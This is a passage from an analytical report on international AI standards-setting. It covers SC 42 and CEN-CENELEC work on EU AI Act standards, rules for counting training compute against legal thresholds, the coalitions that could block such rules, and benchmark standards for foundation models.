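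One of the Chinese-led projects covers generative AI, which produces text or images. In October 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 opened a ballot on *Information technology -- Artificial Intelligence -- Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), with an Alibaba employee as the proposed project leader. The risks in the proposal include easier access to malware and to knowledge about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The planned document will offer only guidance on analysing and treating such risks. SC 42 had approved the project by December 2025.

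Alibaba experts who contribute to this ISO document have also used its framework for a proposed Chinese national standard. One of them told the mirror committee that the document's technical content was unlikely to suit China directly, and that the changes needed would be too large for the national standard to count as an adoption of it. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national standard first. If they do, China will have led work on an international text while following a different one at home. A government that can follow its own standard instead risks little by agreeing to international guidance.

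### Why process standards are easy to agree on

Most SC 42 documents define terms or describe processes. ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms, ISO/IEC 5338 describes the stages of an AI system's life cycle, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing risk. Under a process standard, an organisation identifies its risks, judges how serious they are and decides what to do about them. It usually chooses how much risk to accept, so two companies with very different safety limits could both comply.

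A numerical limit would be much harder to negotiate than a requirement to measure and document. Suppose a standard required the error rates of a hiring system to differ by no more than two percentage points between men and women. Some companies would have to change or withdraw products, and governments with stricter or looser discrimination laws would object to the figure. If the standard only required companies to measure the difference and document their response, each government could set its own limit. Mélanie Gornet argues in a doctoral thesis that standards bodies keep their texts general to avoid hard choices about values, and that the resulting standards are too vague to turn principles into practical compliance measures.

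Many documents also have a lower voting threshold. Of the six published documents that Chinese experts led, only two are full International Standards. A quarter of the votes could not have blocked the other four, which are two Technical Specifications and two Technical Reports. A revision in progress would apparently turn one of the specifications, on measuring the performance of AI classification systems, into a full standard.

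The leaders of ISO, IEC and the ITU took a similarly general approach to human rights in the Seoul Statement of December 2025. They promised to "deepen the understanding of the interplay between international standards and human rights", according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). They also promised to consider social effects in standards work, widen participation and help more countries build AI skills. The statement doesn't commit any committee to a particular rule on a topic such as facial recognition, so states had little reason to fight over the wording, and there is no public account of them doing so.

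### Disputes on record

In October 2024 the British national body objected to a nine-month extension for a project on classifying AI methods, but SC 42 supported it anyway. The resolutions that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) adopted at Versailles record the objection without giving a reason. A specification on unwanted bias in machine learning seems to have needed two ballots before publication, judging by a status report from the ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 working group on trustworthiness. The report doesn't give the votes or explain why a second ballot was needed.

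The evidence is better on ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard. European experts in JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, found two problems with using it for the AI Act. It deals mainly with risks to an organisation's operations rather than the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that the Act covers, and it applies to organisations, while the Act applies to products. Hennessy and Mügge heard both objections from people in JTC 21. The Europeans built on parts of the ISO text but wrote their own quality-management standard, EN 18286. They did not need to defeat ISO/IEC 42001, which remains available for other purposes.

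SC 42 has had no publicly known fight between states over AI agents. In December 2025 an ITU study group prepared *LS/o on new work item of TR.ltf-AAI* (2025), a note informing SC 42 of new work on trust in agents. Meanwhile the Chinese mirror committee was writing nine national guidance documents on agents, on subjects such as identity and communication. SESEC heard that some might later become mandatory. If they do, foreign suppliers could face Chinese rules before an international standard exists.

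The parent committee also reported no rejected AI standard in its published results from the November plenary in Chengdu (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2025) or the May 2026 meeting in São Paulo (ISO/IEC JTC 1), but both documents are short lists of highlights.

### What confidential ballots leave unknown

A coalition could have influenced SC 42 without leaving a public trace. Its members might have persuaded a sponsor to withdraw a proposal, traded a yes vote on one draft for a change to another, or removed a requirement in a working group before any ballot. Without each country's votes and comments, outsiders can't tell these cases from ordinary technical editing.

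Researchers struggle to get this information even from participants. Hennessy and Mügge interviewed ten people, including policymakers and members of JTC 21, who would speak freely only off the record. Two of them said Commission officials had commented on drafts in JTC 21 and SC 42 that didn't match the AI Act. Hennessy and Mügge treat this claim cautiously because they could not verify it. By contrast, the ballots on the NSA's ciphers became well known because the agency and its opponents argued about them in public.

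### The standards the AI Act relies on

The AI Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. Systems that meet these standards are presumed to comply with the requirements the standards cover. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These standards concern high-risk uses, so they would not by themselves give the EU a safety standard for frontier models.

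JTC 21 does most of the European standards bodies' work on AI. *Generative AI and international standardization* (2025) describes this work as the biggest standardization effort in Europe so far, with more than 140 experts in the committee and perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 in the national groups supporting it.

The standards were due in August 2025, but in April of that year CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026. The quality management standard, EN 18286, was ready first. Voting on it closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). Their draft on risk, *AI Risk Management* (2026), had only reached the enquiry stage in May.

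| | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| First requested standard adopted | August 2025 | July 2026 |
| Enquiry on the cybersecurity draft | August 2025 | May 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The cybersecurity dates come from CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), which now lists January 2027 as the publication date. The dates for the legal duties are based on the 16- and 12-month postponements reported in Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

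### Workload or disagreement

Much of the delay was probably inevitable. The Commission allowed a little over two years, although European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Adam Leon Smith, who edited SC 42's document on bias, points out that the Commission asked for standards on subjects that had no established practice. Experts had to work out what a good requirement was before they could argue over its wording.

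Smith names consensus-building in a very large and varied committee as another cause. This was partly a matter of workload, since hundreds of comments take time to answer even when nobody feels strongly about them, and partly a matter of disagreement. Because of the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, Europeans could not simply adopt a finished text, and civil society groups complained that large technology companies had too much influence. None of the published explanations describes a group of governments deliberately delaying the drafts.

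To speed up the work, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 in October 2025 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The working groups would make final comments on these drafts before the public enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, the boards would skip the formal vote and leave the remaining comments for the next edition.

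A small group can save time because its members spend less of it on meetings and comments, and because people who disagree with them have fewer chances to object. Faster progress after October 2025 therefore can't show whether workload or disagreement had been the main problem. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the change could undermine consensus. The leaders of several AI standards asked for the normal process back, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*.

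### From late standards to later law

The missing standards became the official reason for postponing the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said companies should have "standards, specifications and guidelines" before the high-risk rules applied, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. American and European technology companies had also lobbied for looser rules, and the US government had raised concerns. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), dated 29 June, records the EU governments' formal vote on the change.

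The effect of the lobbying is hard to judge, since even strong supporters of the Act could accept that companies needed more time. Still, a coalition that wanted to put off AI duties could learn from this episode that slowing the standards may delay a rule if lawmakers will not apply it until the standards are ready. Slowing the standards also attracts less attention than opposing the law.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and clearer rules for "common specifications", technical requirements that it can adopt itself when standards are not ready. The Brussels Times reports that other organisations could also contribute more easily. These changes would make delaying a draft less effective, because the Commission could write its own requirements and the coalition might lose influence over them.

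### The break with ISO and IEC

CEN and CENELEC can develop a standard in parallel with ISO and IEC, so that one text goes through both approval processes. After the European bodies shortened their procedure, ISO and IEC refused to develop two of the AI Act standards this way. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU AI standard setters' pause of consensus process has international fallout* that the United States and others opposed CEN's leadership of the work.

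Some European national experts worried that stopping the joint work would waste years of effort, while others thought Europe should keep control of standards for its own law, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels Regulatory Assertiveness Collides with Standards Development Process Diplomacy*.

The American side could help end the joint project but could not stop Europe from writing a standard alone, and CEN and CENELEC have since continued with European drafts. Companies that sell worldwide may have to meet two sets of requirements, which gives American firms a reason to want to resume the cooperation. European regulators would also benefit from a shared text, because more foreign suppliers would already follow it.

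### Who decides on requested standards

EU lawmakers tightened the voting rules in 2022, before the AI work fell behind schedule. Hennessy and Mügge attribute the change to the Commission's worry that multinational companies had too many votes, especially in ETSI, the European telecoms standards institute. Companies can join ETSI directly, and some had acquired more votes than the national bodies meant to represent all the interests in their country.

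The result was Regulation 2022/2480, which is why CEN and CENELEC count EEA votes separately on standards the Commission requests. Only EEA national bodies can make decisions such as accepting a request, starting the necessary projects and adopting the finished standards, so American and Chinese companies can't vote directly on any of these.

The rule covers decisions but does not keep foreign companies out of the drafting. A European subsidiary of an American firm can still send experts through a national body, and an expert who writes the first version of a requirement may have more influence than someone who votes on it two years later. Outsiders have trouble checking who these experts are. In September 2025 the EU's ombudswoman opened an inquiry after a civil society group complained that the standards bodies did not have to disclose who took part (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens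 inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025). In November 2026 she asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### How outside countries still shape European standards

The Vienna Agreement links CEN to ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement links CENELEC to IEC. Under them, a text from SC 42 can become a European standard in four steps:

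1. Experts from any member country, including the United States and China, draft the text in SC 42, and national bodies vote on it.
2. CEN and CENELEC adopt the text as it stands, amend it, or use parts of it in a European standard.
3. If the Commission requested the standard, the EEA national bodies decide whether to approve it.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the AI Act and decides whether to cite it in the EU's official journal, which gives the standard its legal effect.

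A country outside Europe has most influence while the ISO/IEC committee is writing the text. According to a report from a European Commission forum, the country's national body may hold that committee's secretariat, as ANSI does in SC 42. About 20 of SC 42's 82 documents overlap with the JTC 21 programme and are marked as contributing to harmonised standards. Europe adopted the risk-management guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, in 2024, and China drew on it for a national standard.

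The later steps let Europeans reject or change what they dislike. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard before citing it. Independent consultants usually do this, but the Commission has chosen to review AI standards itself. Foreign experts who want their wording kept therefore need to make it compatible with the AI Act, and European experts can use the prospect of rejection to bargain for changes in SC 42.

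European countries could bargain harder by voting together, since they may have enough votes in SC 42 to block a draft without allies. But the Commission complained in 2022 that member states, national bodies and companies did not coordinate effectively in international standards work. Hennessy and Mügge's interviewees said the EU wanted to respect the independence of standards bodies and avoid angering other countries. One civil society representative thought the EU was mainly deferring to the United States.

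## Compute reporting standards and the concentration of frontier AI

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to identify which general-purpose models are subject to its strictest duties. California, New York and Illinois use it to decide which developers their AI safety laws cover. If regulators adopted an international standard for counting training compute, it could change which models and developers fall under these rules. Most of the developers affected are in the United States and China, which have only one vote each in ISO and IEC.

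### Where the computing power is

The best public measurement of AI computing power by country is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which covers about 500 large systems and draws mainly on company announcements and public lists. In March 2025, the United States hosted about 75% of these systems' combined performance and China about 15%.

The size of the American lead depends on the unit. A common one is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same performance. In the data, the United States had 850,000 H100-equivalents, China 110,000 and the EU 50,000. The American total was nearly eight times China's, but American systems could do less than five times as many operations per second as Chinese ones. Chinese systems probably compare less well in H100-equivalents because chips that can calculate at low precision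 score higher on that measure.

The data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so a single large addition could noticeably change the national shares. They include about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's, and they probably cover government systems better than private ones. China's share appeared to reach about 40% at the start of 2022, but Pilz and colleagues can't tell whether this was real or a result of missing data. The researchers checked the national shares against other sources and think the overall picture is right. A system's location also doesn't show who uses it, since a company in one country can rent computing power in another.

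More recent figures are by company. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, but some of their data centres are abroad, so the American share by location could be lower. The estimate also misses some owners.

### Who makes the chips and the models

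Chip production is even more concentrated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, with Nvidia supplying over 60%. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

Huawei is China's main alternative to Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory. These figures understate the computing power Chinese developers can use, because they also import, rent and smuggle chips. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia.

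As of early 2025, American companies had trained 18 of the 25 largest models in Epoch AI's database, measured by training compute. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, which uses the same database and runs to August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute for frontier models. The chart divides a multinational model's compute equally among the countries involved. Many of the underlying figures are estimates because developers disclose little.

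Capability is probably less concentrated than computing power. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, while Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3.1. But a small model that does well on a few benchmarks may be worse at combining skills from different subjects. These comparisons can't show how many months Chinese or openly released models are behind the frontier, but they suggest that a compute threshold could miss a capable model from a country with few chips.

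### Two ways to count

A language model learns from text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the usual estimate of training compute, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the American states' threshold of 10^26.

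The formula leaves out some computation that increases with the length of the texts, but this usually makes little difference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that a more detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 gave a result about 6% higher.

A developer can also work from its hardware records. It multiplies the number of chips (*N*), the training time in seconds (*L*), each chip's peak speed (*H*) and the share of that speed it achieved (*U*):

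*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. If 16,000 of them ran at 40% of peak speed, the model in the example would take about 65 days to train.

In 23 cases where both methods were possible, their results differed by an average factor of 1.4. A developer that calculated 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP from its parameters might get 1.1 × 10^26 from its hardware records, and only the second figure would make it subject to the state laws. Erben and colleagues suggest reporting both figures and using their geometric mean, which here is about 0.94 × 10^26.

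The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers choose how to estimate training compute. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, so a developer could report 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold.

The choice of method also affects how much a developer has to reveal. Parameter counts and dataset sizes are often trade secrets, while the number of chips and the training time are usually less sensitive. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware records for regulation partly for this reason. But hardware records can't easily be used to tell one training technique from another, so they work poorly if a standard excludes some techniques.

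### How a counting rule moves a model across the line

Modern training includes several steps that the basic formula doesn't handle well. For example, a model with 150 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. The first two rows of the table add a technique to this model, and the other two describe different models. Results are in units of 10^25 FLOP, so anything above 1 is over the threshold.

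| Technique | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data: a 400-billion-parameter model writes 2 trillion tokens, and the developer trains on the best tenth | Training, plus writing the tokens it kept: 0.93 | Training, plus writing all the tokens: 1.08 |
| Reinforcement learning: the model writes 4 trillion tokens of attempts at problems and learns from a tenth of them | Learning only: 0.94 | Learning and all the attempts: 1.06 |
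| Distillation: a 70-billion-parameter model learns from 5 trillion tokens written by the 400-billion-parameter model | Its own training and the writing: 0.61 | The larger model's training too: 4.21 |
| Sparse model: 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token, and 15 trillion tokens | Active parameters: 0.36 | All parameters: 3.60 |

Each technique puts the model on either side of the line, depending on the rule.

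The European Commission (2025) counts the compute used for synthetic data broadly. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. But it need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, so it could reduce its total by publishing the data. Erben and colleagues would leave out synthetic data that other developers could reuse, although they acknowledge that the AI Act's recital includes synthetic data.

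In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and learns from those that score well. California's law expressly includes the computing power used for this in a model's total, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law leaves open whether to count failed attempts, which can use most of the computing power. When AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go, choosing a move took several hundred times as much computing power as learning from it. DeepSeek used about 20% of the computing power for its R1 model on training after the initial phase, enough to move a model from just below a threshold to well above it.

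Distillation trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The European Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model, so a developer can produce a fairly capable model with a low official total. By contrast, New York's law also covers models distilled from larger ones, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, which was written before the legislature passed the final amendments.

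A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Experts mostly agree on counting only the operations actually performed, which means counting only the active parameters. A standard would still have to specify this, because applying the formula to the total number of parameters in this case gives ten times the correct result.

A standard would also need rules on which operations and activities to count. California counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, while the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. The European Commission leaves safety tests and exploratory experiments out of a model's total, so the total doesn't show how much computing power the developer has. Measuring a data centre would require a different standard, based on the chips installed and who uses them.

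Compute reporting standards also need a rule for who is responsible when one company adapts another's model. According to the European Commission, the EU guidelines treat the adapting company as the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Countries with no frontier developers may care more about this rule than about the main formula, because their companies mostly adapt other companies' models.

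### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold in FLOP | Effective date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California | 10^26 | January 2026 |
| New York | 10^26 | January 2027 |
| Illinois | 10^26 | January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |

A model that crosses the EU threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer must notify the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Under the state laws, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations automatically counts as a frontier model, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

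The thresholds may change. Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold as technology develops (European Commission, *Article 51*). A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments were urging an update, and that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on the most advanced models. In California, a state agency must recommend whether to update the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to Morrison Foerster (2025).

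The US government has not set its own figure. President Biden's 2023 order, since rescinded, used 10^26 for some duties. A more recent order from President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models and left the director of the NSA to set the threshold, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

A compute threshold doesn't necessarily make a model's training compute public. In Illinois, a developer has to calculate the figure to know whether the law applies, but may never have to publish it. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) lists the contents of a transparency report, which include the model's release date, languages and intended uses but not its training compute.

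### Where a standard could come from

In 2025 Erben and colleagues found no standardised way to measure training compute across different kinds of model. The Commission's guidelines are the EU's most detailed official rules, but they don't apply elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI companies, published its own measurement guidance in 2024, and the study for the Commission agrees with most of its technical advice.

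An outside body could bring such a text to SC 42 as a Publicly Available Specification, which would be harder to block than an International Standard but would carry less weight.

The American state laws could give either document some practical force. California's large developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Illinois has a similar requirement. A developer could then cite the international method to show that its count was reasonable, but it would still have to follow any stricter rule in the law itself.

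A standard for counting compute that takes three years to develop could be out of date when it is published. Erben and colleagues say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier, before developers began to spend much more on reinforcement learning. Governments can revise their own guidance faster than SC 42 can produce a standard, so delay there would leave more of the decisions to Brussels and the American states.

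### Three coalitions

Suppose that SC 42 is considering an International Standard for counting training compute, and that all 48 P-members vote and nobody else does.

| Coalition | Veto | Delay | Reshape | Reporting without the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States without frontier compute | Yes, with any 13 members | Yes | Partly, if developers want the standard | Continues in the EU, but most other members would depend on foreign laws |
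| The United States and its developers | Only with 12 allies | Probably, with one ally | Yes, mainly through drafting | Continues under state and EU law |
| The United States and China | Only with 11 allies | Probably | Yes, if they can agree | Continues for models offered in the EU or the three states |

### States without frontier compute

States without frontier compute have most of the votes and plenty of technical reasons to object to the rule for counting compute. For example, a national body could vote no because a draft left out distillation, and that would be hard to dismiss as a political objection.

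But these states want different things. A country with no AI industry may want developers to report as much as possible. A country whose companies adapt foreign models may want a high threshold for counting an adapted model as a new one. A country that rents out data centres may worry that customers will leave if it has to identify them. Thirteen such countries could agree to defeat a draft but fail to agree on a replacement.

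States that vetoed a compute reporting standard would also win few concessions, because developers would lose little without it. A common method would save developers some work, but they can easily run two or three calculations on the same records. Phone makers would lose far more without a common radio standard. Developers that dislike disclosure might even welcome the veto.

The EU is the main exception in this group. It has little frontier compute but already has a threshold, a counting method and the power to impose fines. If an ISO draft conflicted with its guidelines, European national bodies could vote it down, and the Commission would keep using its own method. The rest of the coalition would gain much less, because a government without its own reporting law has no right to see what developers tell the Commission.

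Some governments could ask for different information instead. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Malaysia can do this without hosting a frontier developer or waiting for a standard. But power use is only a rough measure of computing power and doesn't show what a customer is training.

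### The United States and its developers

The United States would need a dozen allies to defeat a draft in SC 42, but it could block a draft by itself under the ITU's traditional approval process. It would therefore have reason to insist that the ITU use that process.

American influence in SC 42 would come mostly from knowledge. Developers have published so little about how they train their reasoning models that Erben and colleagues had to rely partly on informal talks with company employees. They named DeepSeek as the only developer of such models to have shared detailed information. If drafters didn't know how much compute went into failed attempts, an expert from a leading company could probably persuade them to accept a narrow rule. Other members might suspect that the rule suited the company but be unable to prove it.

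The US government and large American developers may not be united. The administration wants lighter regulation, and in December 2025 the president signed an order against state AI laws. OpenAI nevertheless endorsed the Illinois law and published a framework to match the requirements of all three states. Large developers may prefer a narrow, predictable rule for counting compute to a dispute in every state, even if the federal government would rather have no rule.

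Blocking an international standard would not end the reporting duties. The state laws apply to any developer whose models people can use in the state, according to Mondaq, and the AI Act applies to American companies that sell in the EU. Congress could override the state laws or pass a federal law. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is not yet clear what they will do about AI.

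### The United States and China together

The United States and China together had about 90% of measured supercomputing power in 2025. That share would give them a veto under a rule like the IMO's tonnage test, but not in SC 42. They could more easily undermine a standard by refusing to use it, since it would then cover few frontier models.

The United States and China might cooperate to keep a standard narrow. Both governments could object to a rule that made developers report the number and location of their chips, because a rival could then learn how much computing power each country had. China would have another reason to object if some of its chips had reached it in breach of American export controls. Pilz and colleagues think Chinese owners may already have become more secretive about their systems.

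The United States and China are more likely to block a compute reporting standard together than to agree on one. American developers would probably want the standard to count distillation compute broadly if they thought Chinese companies were copying their models, and Chinese developers would want a narrow count. American experts might also prefer a method that relied on hardware records, which Chinese companies could not safely disclose if their chips were smuggled.

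A joint refusal would have the largest effect inside China. European laws and American state laws would still apply to Chinese models offered in those markets. None of the four laws would cover a model that a Chinese company offered only in China, and outsiders would have to estimate its compute from published details or its performance.

### What market access can buy

A government with no AI developers in its own country can require foreign companies to report their compute as a condition of selling there. This leverage should work better for reporting than for stricter safety rules, because reporting takes a developer little effort. A company might withhold a model from Europe to avoid an expensive redesign, but it would probably not give up European customers to avoid reporting a calculation it has already done. The main drawback for developers is the loss of secrecy, which a regulator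 can reduce by accepting hardware records and keeping them confidential.

A state cannot use access to its market, however large, to regulate a model that the developer never sells. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. California's law applies to anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and it requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. If the most capable systems stay inside a company for months before release, the government where the developer is based has more control over reporting than the governments of its foreign customers.

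A market's regulators also can't check the reported compute by themselves. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two estimates, looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, protecting whistleblowers, and getting records from cloud companies. American firms hold most of those records. A European regulator could ask a developer for them, but might need new legal powers or an agreement with the United States to get them directly from the cloud company.

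### Control of the chip supply

US export controls already require some reporting about computing power, without any international standard. Under a rule that took effect in November 2026, suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese or certain other foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA reports that this equals about 750 H100s. The limit can apply to one data centre or to several that share work, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

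This limit is low for frontier training. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule can therefore reveal customers long before they have enough computing power to train the largest models.

Suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers are Chinese, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The US government chose the unit, limit and questions itself, and other countries have to answer if they want the chips. If ISO later wrote a standard for measuring data centres, many would probably already use the American method.

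The information goes mainly to the US government and its suppliers, so the rule gives little help to a coalition that wants to know what American developers are doing. It also covers who has access to chips rather than how much compute was used for a particular model.

Washington could use chip licences to win votes on a standard, much as it used threats of trade and visa measures in the shipping talks. Under the November rule, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences for advanced chips, with an exception for some shipments to American companies. A government waiting for a licence might not want to lead opposition to an American proposal. The threat would work less well where the national body is independent of the ministry that wants the chips.

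Taiwan makes the chips but is not a member of ISO or the ITU, so it has no vote to trade. It could not easily set its own reporting conditions either, because the chips contain American designs and are made with American technology. Huawei gives China some protection against American pressure, but its output is too small to supply many other countries. For now, a coalition that wanted to escape American conditions on chips would have few other suppliers.

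## Evaluation and safety standards for frontier AI

Governments and standards bodies have made some progress on how to test advanced AI models, but they have not agreed on which results are acceptable or what a developer must do if a model does badly. Most countries can vote only on testing methods, because companies and a few governments decide the rest.

### From a test to a duty

A standard for testing whether a model can break into a certain kind of computer system would specify the task, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts. If the model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 10% for one attempt, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. Two laboratories could therefore publish very different scores for the same model without either making a mistake. Experts can fix this by agreeing on the number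 of attempts, which would put nobody at much of a disadvantage.

Agreeing on an acceptable result is harder because countries gain different amounts from a new model. Suppose releasing a model is worth *B* to a country, and a disaster it caused would do the country *H* in harm. The country should want the release only if the probability of disaster is below *B*/*H*. For a country that hosts the developer, *B* might be 100 and *H* 1,000, so it would accept a risk of up to 10%. A country that only buys the model might gain 10 and face the same harm, so it would accept no more than 1%. If a test that both countries trust puts the risk at 5%, they will still disagree about the release.

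Imposing a duty is harder still, because a developer whose model fails an evaluation might have to delay it, restrict who can use it or retrain it. The host country would lose revenue and perhaps its lead over a rival, while most other countries would lose little. Someone would also have to check that the developer had complied, and rival governments may not trust each other's inspectors.

The choice of test is tied to how people plan to use the result. INESIA, the French evaluation institute, advises evaluators with limited resources to start with the decision a test will inform and the results that would change that decision, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models. A government that expects to lose an argument about safety limits therefore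 has a reason to contest the tests first.

### The ITU's benchmark for foundation models

Recommendation F.748.44 covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with rules for scoring the answers. According to the table of contents of ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), it deals with test data, methods and tools, and six model qualities: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. Testers can score the answers automatically or by hand. The test data include multiple-choice and more subjective questions at several levels of difficulty, according to ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*.

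The standard is meant to help companies improve their models and help buyers choose between them. None of the chapter headings concerns dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and neither the headings nor the ITU summary mentions a pass mark. A high score would not show that a model was safe, since strong reasoning and a lot of chemistry knowledge might make it more dangerous.

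The ITU work programme names four editors, Xu Han, Sun Li, Yuntao Wang and Qing Liu, but not their employers. It lists no supporting members, so the public record doesn't show which companies or governments wanted the standard.

The ITU registered the project in June 2024 and approved the text on 16 March 2025, less than nine months later. According to the ITU record, it used the alternative approval process, and the study group had consented to the draft on 24 January. The speed suggests that few governments saw the text as a safety rule worth contesting.

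A companion standard, F.748.77, followed in December 2025. It sets out a general procedure for assessing foundation models and adds security to the criteria. The ITU lists SC 42 and an IEEE committee as liaisons for this work, so both committees at least had a way to follow it.

### A testing system led from China

F.748.44 could matter more once an organisation runs the tests. In July 2026, at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, its supporters launched an international initiative to develop a testing system based on it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that they describe the system as global public infrastructure and that the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) leads the effort. A workshop at the summit covered evaluation methods, sets of indicators and "global benchmarking", according to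 a programme published by Future Ethics (2026).

The operators of such a system would have to choose the questions, replace them as models improve and publish the scores. These choices could affect a model's ranking more than anything in the Recommendation, and ITU members might not vote on them. Keeping the questions secret would make it harder for developers to train their models on them, but other countries would then have to trust the operator.

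Regional projects could help a testing system spread. At the same summit, the RCC, the group of mostly former Soviet states, presented a Central Asian "sandbox" for AI benchmarking, which it is setting up with two Russian universities. The RCC's *Benchmarks and AI Testing* (2026) supports the case for a shared test by saying that countries need common rules before they can confidently use AI in telecoms and public services, but it does not say whether the sandbox will use F.748.44.

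### SC 42's documents and American drafts

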